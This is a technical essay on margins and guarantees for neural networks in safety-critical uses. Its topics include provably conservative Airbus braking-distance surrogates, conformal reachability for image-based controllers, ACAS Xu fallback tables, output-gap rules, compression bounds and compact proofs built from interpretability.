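A guarantee of 4 in 10,000 still allows some under-estimates. In *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021) look for a network that provably never under-estimates anywhere in its domain. No finite number of samples can prove this for an arbitrary reference, which could rise sharply between two of them. The researchers assume the reference is monotonic, meaning raising any input never lowers the output. If an input has the opposite effect, they can reverse its sign.

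The Highway Code's stopping distances illustrate the method. A car needs 36 metres to stop from 40 mph and 53 metres from 50 mph. If the distance never falls as speed rises, 53 metres is enough at every speed in between. The researchers would train the network to give at least 53 metres at 40 mph, and build it so that its output never falls as speed rises. At 44 mph the network then gives at least 53 metres, and the true distance is at most 53.

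With several inputs, the researchers divide the domain into boxes. They take the reference's value at the upper corner of each box, where all the inputs are highest, and require the network to reach at least this value at the lower corner. They call these pairs of corners and required values majoring points. For any conditions x in the box,

network at x ≥ network at lower corner ≥ reference at upper corner ≥ reference at x

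The network itself is easy to make monotonic. If none of its weights is negative and its activation functions never decrease, its output can't decrease when an input increases. During training, the researchers set any negative weight to zero. They then check the trained network at each of the finitely many majoring points. If it fails at any of them, they enlarge the network and train again.

Larger boxes lead to larger over-estimates. In the example, the network over-estimates the braking distance by 17 metres at 40 mph, and splitting the range at 45 mph reduces this to about 9 metres. With six inputs, however, halving every side of every box multiplies the number of boxes by 64. To limit this, the researchers also use an adaptive method that keeps splitting boxes only where the reference changes a lot.

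The approach was tested on an Airbus simulation with six inputs. The paper doesn't name the quantity the simulation calculates, but the aircraft compares it with a threshold before starting an action, and an under-estimate could lead the aircraft to start the action when it isn't safe. The table gives the root mean square error.

| Method | Root mean square error | Over-estimates on test data | Proven for the whole domain |
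|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Trained on values raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Majoring points on a regular grid | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Majoring points adapted to the data | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

The provably safe network's error was over 90 times that of the ordinary one. In the braking-distance experiment, shifting the network to over-estimate multiplied the typical error by about five. The comparison is loose because the two experiments may concern different quantities.

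Most of the extra error came from the regular grid, whose 150,000 points amount to only about seven values per input when spread evenly over six inputs. On average, the value required at a lower corner was already 262.7 above the reference's value there, an excess that a more accurate network could not have removed.

The researchers nevertheless consider the results acceptable for the application. With the network, the aircraft would start the action less often than with the original simulation, and only when the simulation would also allow it. The network also takes up much less memory, since it stores about 17,000 numbers instead of a table of 150,000 values. The network trained on raised values had almost the same error and did not under-estimate at any test point, but without a proof, its designers could not rule out an under-estimate elsewhere.

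The proof holds only if the reference is monotonic. The researchers can guarantee this for their network from its weights, but they can't establish it for a black-box physics model by running it many times. Even a formula that should always rise may drop somewhere, as the Model Code formula for shear does at a concrete strength of 70 megapascals. A statistical guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the reference.

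The statistical method also works for any number of inputs, whereas dividing the inputs into boxes soon becomes impossible as their number grows. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes a research network for aircraft maintenance that has 216 inputs. Even dividing each input into just two ranges would produce about 10⁶⁵ boxes.

Ducoffe's 2022 slides also describe a way to verify an already trained network. Software calculates limits on the network's output within each box and compares them with limits on the reference, which again come from monotonicity or from a detailed table. This gives a proven range for the network's error across the whole domain. If the lower end of that range is −20, adding 20 to the network's output makes it provably conservative. The software can tighten the limits on the network by dividing the boxes further, without running the physics model again.

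### Other landings than the sampled ones

The probability in the shifted network's guarantee refers to the distribution from which the researchers drew their samples. This may be uniform over a range of conditions or based on real flights. With uniform sampling, a strong tailwind on a wet runway is as likely as any other combination of conditions, even if pilots rarely encounter it.

The network could meet a guaranteed rate of 4 in 10,000 and still always under-estimate in a region covering 0.04% of the domain. If 1% of real landings fall in this region, the true rate is 1%, or 25 times the guaranteed one. More generally, if no set of conditions is more than r times as common in service as in the samples, the true rate is at most r times the guaranteed rate. An engineer could use this to adjust the guarantee, but would first need to know how often the rare conditions occur in service.

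Widening the domain can also make the guarantee less informative. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities require the stated domain to include more than the expected operating conditions. If half of the samples represent landings that never happen, and all the under-estimates are in the other half, the rate of under-estimates in real landings is twice the sampled rate. The guarantee doesn't apply outside the domain, just as a criticality bias doesn't apply outside its area of applicability.

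Behaviour near a sampled point can also differ from behaviour at the point itself. In the maintenance network, which predicts 81 stresses from 216 load inputs, Ducoffe's team checked whether small changes in the loads could push a predicted stress outside an allowed band. They found such changes for about 45% of 1,000 test points. The team used the network's gradients to search for these changes, so a random sample would rarely contain them. This result doesn't invalidate a guarantee for random conditions, but it does make the guarantee weak evidence about a landing where something, such as a faulty sensor, pushes the inputs in an unfavourable direction.

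A shifted network can also predict a shorter distance when the speed rises, while still over-estimating at both speeds. Ducoffe therefore treats monotonicity as a separate safety requirement. Her colleagues checked it for a braking-distance network with an exact solver in less than ten hours on a laptop.

### Errors in the physics model

Ducoffe and colleagues compare the network with a simulator, not with measured landings. If the simulator is wrong, the network learns the error, and the calibration set contains it too.

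Suppose the physics model predicts that an aircraft will brake to a stop in 1,000 metres, but the runway provides 5% less friction than in the model. The aircraft will need about 1,053 metres, because braking distance is inversely proportional to braking force. A shift of 12 metres covers less than a quarter of the difference. Simulating another million landings with the same model would not expose the friction error, just as no one could find the Highway Code's error about reaction times from its table alone.

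The shift therefore corresponds to the bias and uncertainty terms in a criticality calculation, but not to the administrative margin. It covers an error that the researchers have measured in great detail. Any error in the physics model needs a separate allowance.

### What the landing rules add

Aviation rules already add large margins to calculated landing distances. ForeFlight's *Landing Distance Matters* explains that the distance in an aircraft's flight manual combines three stages of the landing, including the final approach through the air. Under American and European airline rules, a jet can normally depart for an airport only if this distance is no more than 60% of the available runway, a factor of 1.67. For a wet runway, the required length is normally 15% greater, which raises the factor to 1.92. Turboprops may use 70%, a factor of 1.43.

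A jet with a flight-manual distance of 1,200 metres therefore needs a dry runway of 2,000 metres or a wet one of 2,300. Crews also recalculate the distance before landing from the conditions reported at the time. American guidance recommends adding at least 15% to that result, which would turn 1,200 metres into 1,380.

A shift of 12 metres is small compared with these margins, but the network needs its own allowance to avoid the double counting that was also a risk with aircraft structures. The landing factors already allow for pilots who touch down or brake late, and for runways that are more slippery than reported. A landing that goes wrong in these ways may need all 180 metres of the 15% margin, leaving nothing for the network's error. With a separate allowance, nobody has to decide how much of the landing factor can be used for that error.

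An on-board warning system may also have less room for a large safety margin than a flight planner. It estimates the distance for the landing in progress from the aircraft's actual speed and position. Multiplying that estimate by 1.67 would trigger warnings on many safe landings, so a small, well-measured shift is more valuable there than in planning.

### European guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing rules for neural networks in stages. It divides applications into three levels. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works in a team with them, and Level 3 is advanced automation, possibly with no person present. The second issue of EASA's concept paper gives guidance for machine learning at the first two levels. A network that warns pilots about a short runway would probably fall under Level 1.

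In November 2025 EASA moved from guidance towards regulation. It published proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness on 10 November, according to the Czech CAA's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The specifications were drafted in response to the EU's AI Act and cover supervised and unsupervised learning, so they would apply to a network trained to imitate a physics model. They also include guidance on AI assurance and human factors. The consultation was to last three months, according to Unmanned Airspace.

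The proposal is generic and doesn't by itself change the rules for each kind of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the individual domains. EASA expects to amend regulations on subjects from pilot licensing to aerodromes, and all the related certification specifications. It has also invited comments on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3.

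EASA's approach requires developers to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the braking-distance network, developers would have to decide which landings the probability refers to. The acceptable value of ε is a separate decision. A rate of 4 in 10,000 might be tolerable for a warning system that backs up a crew's own calculation, but hardly for a system that replaces that calculation.

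## Neural controllers verified through simpler copies

A controller acts many times in a row, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Its errors therefore carry over, unlike those of Airbus's network, which predicts a single distance for each landing. To show that a controller is safe, an engineer has to consider whole runs.

Engineers usually verify neural controllers with reachability analysis. The engineer chooses a set of starting states, such as all positions and speeds within certain limits. Software then computes a set containing every state the system could be in after one step, then after two steps, and so on. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, no run from those starting states becomes unsafe within the steps computed. This works for small networks that take a few physical quantities as input. It is hard to apply to networks that steer from camera images,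 because an image has thousands of pixels and nobody has an equation for the image a real camera will produce in a given state.

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, get around this by training small networks to imitate the image-based one. They analyse the copies, then enlarge the results to allow for differences between the copies and the original.

### Enlarging a reachable set

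Each copy receives the exact position and speed instead of an image. The researchers train it to match the original's actions and to have a low Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. A low constant makes the reachable sets tighter but can make the imitation worse. Where one copy disagrees too much with the original, they divide the starting region and train a separate copy for each part.

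Suppose a car must be beyond position 0.45 after 60 steps, and the copy's reachable set at that step runs from 0.50 to 0.58. If the original controller never puts the car more than 0.04 from where the copy would, the car ends up between 0.46 and 0.62 and meets the requirement. If the bound is 0.06 instead, the range starts at 0.44 and the engineer can't confirm that the car is safe, even if every real run would succeed.

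Geng and colleagues tried enlarging two quantities, the trajectory and the action. For the trajectory, they started both controllers from the same state, recorded the largest distance between the two systems at any step, and added it to the edge of every reachable set. For the action, they recorded the largest difference between the two controllers' outputs, widened the copy's range of possible actions by that amount at every step, and used the software to compute where the wider range could lead.

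### The third-largest disagreement in 60 runs

Nobody can compute the true maximum disagreement, because that would mean searching all possible images. The researchers estimate a bound with conformal prediction, the ranking argument that also applied to the braking-distance errors. They make k runs that they did not use in training, rank the disagreements from smallest to largest, and take number

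r = (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the accepted failure rate. With 60 runs and α = 0.05, r is 58, so the margin is the third-largest disagreement. A new run is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking, and it exceeds the margin only if it takes one of the top three. The probability of that is 3/61, or 4.9%. With fewer than 19 runs, r is larger than k and there is no finite margin at 95%.

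The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that the future run comes from the same distribution as the 60. Each starting state must be as likely as it was in those runs, and the camera and controller must behave as before. If the lighting changes, the ranking provides no guarantee.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 60 runs the researchers could have drawn. Any particular set has a 42% chance of giving a margin that covers fewer than 95% of future runs, and a 5% chance of giving one that covers fewer than 90%. Setting the margin to the largest of the 60 disagreements instead would give 95% confidence that it covers at least 95% of future runs, by the same rule that requires 59 criticality experiments.

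A theorem in *Bridging Dimensions* states that the enlarged sets contain every run from the starting region with 95% probability. Sixty random runs can't support that claim. If 1% of the starts lead to a huge disagreement, the third-largest disagreement among 60 runs will miss it about 98% of the time, and the enlarged sets will then leave those runs out. It is safer to read the result as a statement about one randomly chosen start. The published algorithm also retrains a copy until its measured disagreement is small enough, which favours measurements that are low by chance unless someone repeats the final measurement on fresh runs.

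### How an action error grows

The effect of a small action error depends on the system. Take one with a single state x and control input u:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t)

If the copy's input differs from the original's by at most e at every step, the two states differ by at most be after one step. After two steps the difference can be be + a·be, because the system has multiplied the first error by a and a new one has joined it. After n steps the bound is

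be × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = be × (aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1)

| Steps | Bound for a = 1.1 | Bound for a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 be | 1 be |
| 10 | 16 be | 6.5 be |
| 20 | 57 be | 8.8 be |
| 40 | 443 be | 9.9 be |

After 20 steps, the same surrogate error requires a margin more than six times as large in the unstable system as in the stable one. In the stable system, old errors fade and the bound never exceeds 10be, no matter how long it runs. An engineer who knows only that a copy's actions are accurate to within e therefore can't tell how large the margin on the state should be.

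These are worst cases, in which every error acts in the same direction. If each error is equally likely to be +e or −e, the typical deviation after 20 steps with a = 1.1 is only about 14.5be.

Feedback can also reduce the bound. The table compares the two inputs at the same moment, when the systems may already be in different states. Suppose instead that the controllers differ by at most e when they see the same state, that b = 1, and that the copy sets u = −0.2x. Each step then multiplies an existing deviation by 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so the bound after 20 steps is 8.8e instead of 57e. An analysis that lets the action take any value in its range loses this benefit.

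### What the enlargement cost

Geng and colleagues tested their method on three standard control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and balancing a pole on a cart. They divided the starting states into small cells and counted a cell as truly safe if all ten simulated runs from it reached the goal. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that each method failed to verify at the 95% level. The last column is for conformal prediction applied to the original controller without a copy.

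| Task | Copies | Trajectory enlarged | Action enlarged | No copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 20.6% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| Mountain car | 10 | 27.9% | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 25.5% | 27.6% | 33.0% |

Some of these losses come from the reachability software, which computes sets that are larger than necessary. But enlarging the action did worse in every task, and with a single copy for the pendulum it missed 94% of the safe cells. The researchers attribute this to loose bounds on a single copy's actions. Error growth probably contributes too, because the software applies the worst-case action error at every step, whereas a measured trajectory already includes the effect of errors cancelling out.

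The methods rarely declared an unsafe cell safe. The worst multi-copy result was for the mountain car with enlarged trajectories, where 2.1% of the "safe" verdicts were wrong, within the permitted 5%. Adding noise to the pendulum's state before generating each image increased the missed share from 20.6% to 47.3% with enlarged trajectories, but produced no wrong "safe" verdicts. The runs that set the margin included the noise, so the noise also widened the margin.

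### From simulator to deployment

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) start from a simulator whose equations are unavailable or too complicated to analyse. They train a network to predict a whole run from its starting state, compute that network's reachable set, and enlarge it. The network predicts all the steps at once, so its errors don't feed into later predictions, but it takes longer to train.

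Their main example is a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, hovering for 100 steps of 0.05 seconds. Each run has 1,200 predicted values, and the margin has to hold for all of them together. Earlier work set a separate margin for each value and added up the failure probabilities. For 99.99% confidence in the whole run, each value could fail only once in 12 million runs, so calibration would take about that many. Hashemi and colleagues instead scale the 1,200 errors to make them comparable and rank runs by their largest scaled error. This requires at least 9,999 runs, and they used 20,000. In a separate test, the enlarged set contained all 10,000 runs.

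The method allows for a difference between the simulator and the real system by assuming a limit τ on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. If τ is 0.15, the margin must cover the error in 95% of simulated runs to guarantee that it covers the error in at least 80% of real runs.

With τ = 0.15, no margin can be guaranteed to cover more than 85% of real runs, however many simulations the engineer does, because up to 15% of real runs might involve behavior that never occurs in the simulator. The table shows how many test runs had errors within the margin when the researchers changed the system after calibration.

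| System | Guarantee | τ allowed for | Within margin | Within margin if τ is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 80% | 0.15 | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, larger change | 70% | 0.25 | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Ignoring the change broke the guarantee on the error in all three cases. The quadcopter's enlarged reachable set still contained every test run, because the software had computed the network's reachable set loosely. For the oscillator, a small test problem, the researchers computed the network's reachable set exactly, and the enlarged set contained only 56.5% of runs when they ignored the change. The loose calculation for the quadcopter had hidden an inadequate margin, as unrecorded slack in an old safety factor can.

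A guarantee of 70% or 80% would hardly support a safety case. The "deployed" systems were also simulations with extra noise, and the researchers estimated the distance from 300,000 runs. A real project would have to estimate τ from far fewer flights. If that estimate is too low, the guarantee fails, and nothing in the simulated data reveals the failure.

### Attempts to shrink the margin

Much of the later work tries to reduce conservatism. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the margin vary with the state, since a camera may blur more at high speed, for example. It bounds the error in what a network perceives and assumes that the system's equations are known. The state space is divided into regions, each with its own margin. With five regions, each margin has to hold with 99% probability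 to give 95% overall, which takes at least 99 runs instead of 19. One of the paper's two methods for choosing the regions gives more weight to early errors, because these have longer to accumulate. In the mountain car task, the reachable sets were much smaller than with margins that vary only over time.

Other researchers account for the margin while training the network, as Airbus's researchers did with their shifted loss. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, do this for robots that act on camera images. They calibrate a margin on the action over whole runs with small changes in camera position. The training reduced the margin without making the robots worse at their tasks. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) goes further by including the conformal intervals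 in the controller's training objective, using a second network to approximate them. The approximated intervals can guide training, but they don't have the conformal guarantee.

Another approach copies the camera instead of the controller. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, train a network to generate the image for each state, then analyse the original controller together with this artificial camera. The bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an earlier kind of image generator. The proof covers only the artificial camera, though. Applying it to the real camera would require a bound on the difference in the controller's actions, and training minimises only the average difference. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) analyses image-based controllers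 without training a copy and produces useful sets for several steps, but these also loosen over longer periods.

### Collision advisories and a fallback table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second it chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. It looks up the choice in tables that take about 4 gigabytes, too much for most aircraft computers. Neural networks can store nearly the same information in far less space.

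Nobody can make such a network safe by shifting its output, because the advisories have no conservative direction. A left turn avoids one aircraft and hits another. (An engineer could require a clear gap between the scores of the best and second-best advisories, which is the approach of the next section.)

Average agreement with the table is a poor guide to a network's safety, because 95% of the table's entries above 10,000 feet of separation are "clear of conflict" and are easy to match. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* that agreement fell as the aircraft got closer. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a tool for proving properties of networks, notes that testing can't rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous network either, even with 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early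 Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found the compressed system unsafe by analysing the network together with the aircraft's motion.

Damour and colleagues keep the original table wherever they can't prove that the network agrees with it. They divide the possible situations into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. A box passes if every advisory the network could give inside it matches the table's advisory at one of the corners. A fast tool checks each box first and returns "yes" or "unknown", and slower exact solvers then check the unknown ones. The aircraft stores the table entries for all the boxes that fail. In flight, a simple check determines whether the current situation is in one of these boxes. If it is, the aircraft uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

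An unproven box therefore takes extra memory but does not reduce safety. The extra memory was small, at most 162 kilobytes for a network of about 122 megabytes, though published figures for the stored boxes disagree. The researchers checked only 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds that are usually the worst case. That took two to three days per network, and covering all speeds would require checking 36.8 million boxes.

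*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source versions for two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The networks matched 99.65% and 97.77% of the original table entries, respectively, and stored corrections supply the rest. Together, the network and corrections took up 4.8 mebibytes in the first system and 223 in the second. In the larger system, the corrections covered only 2.23% of the entries but used more than 99% of the memory. A less accurate network would have needed more corrections, but the combined system would have been just as correct.

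Their guarantee covers only the points in the table, and the system rounds each real situation to the nearest one. If the table's 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder's actual bearing may differ by up to 4.5 degrees from the one the system uses. Damour and colleagues' boxes also cover the space between the points, but where a box's corners have different advisories, the network may give any of them. If one corner has "strong left" and another has "strong right", the network passes the check with either advisory.

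Both designs take the table as the reference, so they reproduce any bad advice in it. They also need a correct answer for every situation in which the network might be wrong. ACAS Xu has these answers because engineers had computed the whole table before anyone trained a network. A controller that steers from camera images has no such table, so its designers can't replace the margin with such a fallback.

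## Output gaps and compact proofs in small networks

A network that chooses a collision advisory, a digit or the next word of a sentence normally computes a score, called a logit, for each possible output and picks the output with the highest logit. An engineer can't add a margin by shifting the answer, as Airbus's researchers did, but can require a margin between the logits, because they are ordinary numbers.

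### A safety factor on average error

An early proposal for machine learning put the safety factor on a different quantity, the model's average error. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, starts from the usual measure of a model's quality, its risk. Here risk means the average loss over all the cases the model might meet, where the loss measures how wrong one prediction is. A developer can't know this average exactly, because the cases in use may differ from the training data. Varshney writes θ for whatever is unknown, such as the mix of patients at a hospital. If R(h, θ) is the risk of model h under conditions θ, and R*(θ) is the risk of the best model that someone who knew θ could have chosen, the safety factor is

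max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

and the safety margin is the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ). The developer looks for a model that keeps one of these small.

Suppose a diagnostic model has an error rate of 2% at one hospital, where the best possible model would have 1%, and 13% at another, where the best possible would have 10%. The ratio of the model's error rate to the best possible rate is largest at the first hospital (2), but the difference between the rates is largest at the second (3 percentage points). A developer who minimises the largest ratio may therefore choose a different model from one who minimises the largest difference.

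Unlike an engineer's safety factor, Varshney's ratio compares a model with the best available model, which may be poor. At the second hospital, a model with a perfect ratio of 1 would still misdiagnose one patient in ten.

The formula takes the worst case over conditions, but within each condition it still averages over patients. Varshney notes that averages are a weak guide to safety, because a model that doctors use on only a handful of patients may do much worse than its average. One remedy is to let θ also cover uncertainty about which patients turn up, so that the developer limits the largest error and not just the average. That would require knowing how the model does on every kind of possible patient, including kinds with no data. *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, which Varshney published later in 2016, keeps the safety reserve as one of four strategies and repeats the warning that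 minimising average training error isn't always enough.

### The output-gap rule

For a surrogate, it is more useful to ask whether it and the original give the same output for a particular input. Suppose each of the surrogate's logits is within e of the original's corresponding logit. The surrogate's highest logit is 4.0, for output A, and its second highest is 2.5, for output B. Its output gap, the difference between these two logits, is 1.5.

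The original's logit for A is at least 4.0 − e, and its logit for B is at most 2.5 + e. In the worst case the two errors act against each other, and the original's gap is

(4.0 − e) − (2.5 + e) = 1.5 − 2e

If e = 0.5, the original network gives A at least 3.5 and B at most 3.0, so it also chooses A. If e = 0.8, it might give A 3.2 and B 3.3, and choose B. The other outputs are further behind A than B is, so the same calculation covers them. In general, the two networks choose the same output whenever the output gap is greater than 2e.

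The ratio of the gap to the required gap works like a safety factor. With an error e of 0.5, the required gap is 1.0 and the ratio is 1.5. With e = 0.8, the required gap is 1.6 and the ratio is only 0.94. The gap means little without e, because a network whose logits are all ten times larger has ten times the gap and probably ten times the error. If the ratio is too low, the networks may still agree, but these numbers can't guarantee it.

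The rule can be stricter than necessary. If every logit of the surrogate is 3 too high, e is 3, but the choice doesn't change. An engineer who can bound the error in the difference between two logits needs only a gap larger than that bound, not twice the bound.

It also needs a worst-case bound on the error. Suppose tests show only that the error stays within e on 99.9% of inputs, and 5% of inputs have a sufficient gap. The 0.1% of inputs with larger errors could then make up as much as 2% of those with a sufficient gap, and the networks may disagree on all of them.

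Some networks, including most language models in ordinary use, convert the logits into probabilities and draw an output at random instead of always picking the one with the highest logit. The gap can't guarantee the same draw, but the bound on the logits still limits the error in the probabilities. If no logit is off by more than e, no probability is off by more than a factor of exp(2e), which is about 2.7 for e = 0.5. An output to which the surrogate gives a probability of one in a million then has a probability of at most about 2.7 in a million in the original.

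### Bounds for a compressed network

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) used an output gap to study why large networks do well on new data. A network with far more parameters (adjustable numbers) than training examples could memorise the examples. The researchers showed that a much smaller network would give nearly the same logits on the training data. A small network can memorise less, so if it does well on the training data, it probably does well on new data too.

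Suppose the compressed network has q parameters, each of which can take r values, and there are m training examples. Then, with high probability, its error rate on new data is at most

(share of training examples on which the original fails to favour the right answer by more than γ) + a term proportional to √(q log r / m)

where γ is the required gap. The second term comes from counting. There are r^q possible compressed networks, and each has a small chance of looking better on the training examples than it really is, much as each of the 1,000 possible shifts could mislead Airbus's engineers. With 1,000 parameters of 16 possible values each and 50,000 examples, the standard calculation adds about 17 percentage points to the error rate. With 20 million such parameters the term is far above 100%, and the bound is useless.

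The output gap makes it possible to apply the original network's training results to the compressed one. Where the original scores the right answer far enough above the others, the small errors from compression can't change which answer comes out on top.

However, Arora and colleagues' general definition lets each logit change by γ and mistakenly requires a gap of only γ, instead of the 2γ needed under the rule above. With γ = 1, a network with logits of 1.2 and 0 could be compressed into one with logits of 0.2 and 1, which changes the predicted output. Halving the permitted error fixes the definition. Their theorem for fully connected networks avoids the problem because it limits the square root of the summed squared errors to γ/√2, so two logits can move relative to each other by at most γ.

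The bound applies only to the compressed network, not the original, as Arora and colleagues point out. They compare the two networks' logits only on the training examples. On a new image, the original's logits could be quite different, and the proof doesn't rule out the original being wrong where the compressed network is right. The guarantee would carry over if someone showed that the two networks behave alike on every possible input. *Compression based bound for non-compressed network* (2019) took up this problem, and *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network.

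Arora and colleagues applied the theorem to VGG-19, an image classifier with 92% accuracy on images outside its training set. By a count that ignores constants and the effect of depth, about 23,000 parameters could replace the 2.4 million in one late layer. But the same count gives 3.5 million for an early layer that has only 590,000. The 3.5 million is about 70 times the number of training images, so the resulting limit on the error rate is well over 100%, which guarantees nothing. The bound is still many orders of magnitude better than earlier ones, and it helps to explain why some networks generalise better than others. The researchers acknowledge that a set of test images gives a better estimate of the error rate itself.

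### Agreement where one network is confident

Engineers often prune a network, removing connections to make it faster. Someone who has already validated the original would like to prove that the pruned network makes the same choices. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) explains why this is usually impossible over a large range of inputs. Pruning always changes the logits a little, and where the original's output gap is close to zero, even a tiny change can reverse the choice.

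Their solution is to require agreement only on inputs where the original's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen output, is at least δ. All the other outputs then share at most 1 − δ. The chosen output is therefore at least δ/(1 − δ) times as probable as any other, and since a difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, the output gap is at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

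The last column of the table combines this with the output-gap rule.

| Original's confidence | Output gap is at least | Logit error must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 99.99999% | 16.1 | 8.06 |

The software also has to bound the difference between the networks. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, tracks this difference directly through both networks, layer by layer. Computing a range for each network's logit and subtracting one from the other can give a much looser bound. If both logits can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, subtraction allows a difference of up to 10, even if the two never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input.

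VeryDiff was tested on pruned networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where the networks have to be very fast. It proved agreement with the original networks in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier. For three networks, however, the guarantees were very narrow, because both tools could prove agreement only where the original was at least 99.99999% confident.

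The guarantee is also hard to use in practice because it depends on the original network's confidence, and nobody runs the original once the pruned network has replaced it. For use in operation, it seems better to prove that the two networks agree wherever the pruned network is confident, since its output gap can be measured directly.

Teuber and colleagues treat the original and its confidence as trustworthy, but Varshney gives a reason for caution. In a region with few or no training examples, the boundary between two outputs depends on the model's built-in tendencies, so a large distance from it is little reason for confidence. A wide gap there keeps small errors in the surrogate from changing the choice, but the choice may have little basis in the training data.

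### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's parameters what steps it carries out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such an explanation could help prove that a network is accurate with less computation. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single layer and started from different random parameters. Only 16.8 million sequences of four numbers are possible, so the researchers could check every one. On average, the networks got 99.92% right.

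A transformer weighs its inputs against one another in a step called attention, and these networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. They then copy the number with the most weight to the output. There is also a direct path from the last number to the output, but it has very little effect.

Averages from the trained networks allow a rough check with the output-gap rule. If all the attention goes to the largest number, copying puts its logit about 21.7 above the others. The direct path typically changes a logit by about 2.5 either way, so it could close the gap by about 5, which leaves more than 16. In the sequence 62, 62, 62, 63, however, the 63 gets 53% of the attention and the three 62s together get 47%, so the gap shrinks to about 1.5. This is less than the allowance of 5 for the direct path, so the check cannot confirm the answer even if the network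 is right.

The proofs work in a similar way. To test an explanation, researchers usually replace the parts of the network that it leaves out with zeros or average values. Gross and colleagues instead assume the most harmful values. If the right answer still scores highest, the sequence counts as correct, and otherwise as a failure. The proven accuracy can therefore be lower than the network's true accuracy but never higher.

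They wrote 102 versions of the proof. The table shows some of them, with the average result for the 151 networks.

| Method | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

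If one of these small transformers is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequence with four. The method in the second row uses this property to make the proof about four million times shorter, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

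The last two rows differ only in how they handle sums. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to the gap and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but a proof that uses the lowest value of each part separately adds 0 and −10 to get −10, as if y could be 0 and 10 at once. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by first moving the average effect of y from one part to the other, which doubles the proven accuracy.

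Better explanations also led to tighter bounds. Some of the proofs replace the attention scores with a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. In networks where this pattern was more dominant, proofs of the same length established a higher accuracy, although the relationship was loose.

### When unexplained errors add up

The single-pattern simplification worked well when the researchers applied it to the attention scores as a whole. The scores are the product of several tables of parameters, and simplifying each table before multiplying would take even less computation. Each simplification caused only a small error, but without an explanation of how these errors combined, the researchers had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proven accuracy was worthless.

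Suppose 100 unexplained parts of a network can each change a logit by up to 0.05. In the worst case, e is 5, and the output gap has to exceed 10. If each part instead pushes the logit up or down by 0.05 at random, the typical total is only 0.5. Errors in a controller can grow in a similar way, but over successive time steps rather than within a single calculation.

Measurements suggest that the worst case is rare. When Arora and colleagues added random noise 10% the size of the signal at one layer of VGG-19, its relative effect shrank rapidly in the layers above. Older bounds, which assume that every layer stretches an error as much as it can, gave far too large results for the same network. But the errors of a simplified explanation, unlike this noise, may not be random.

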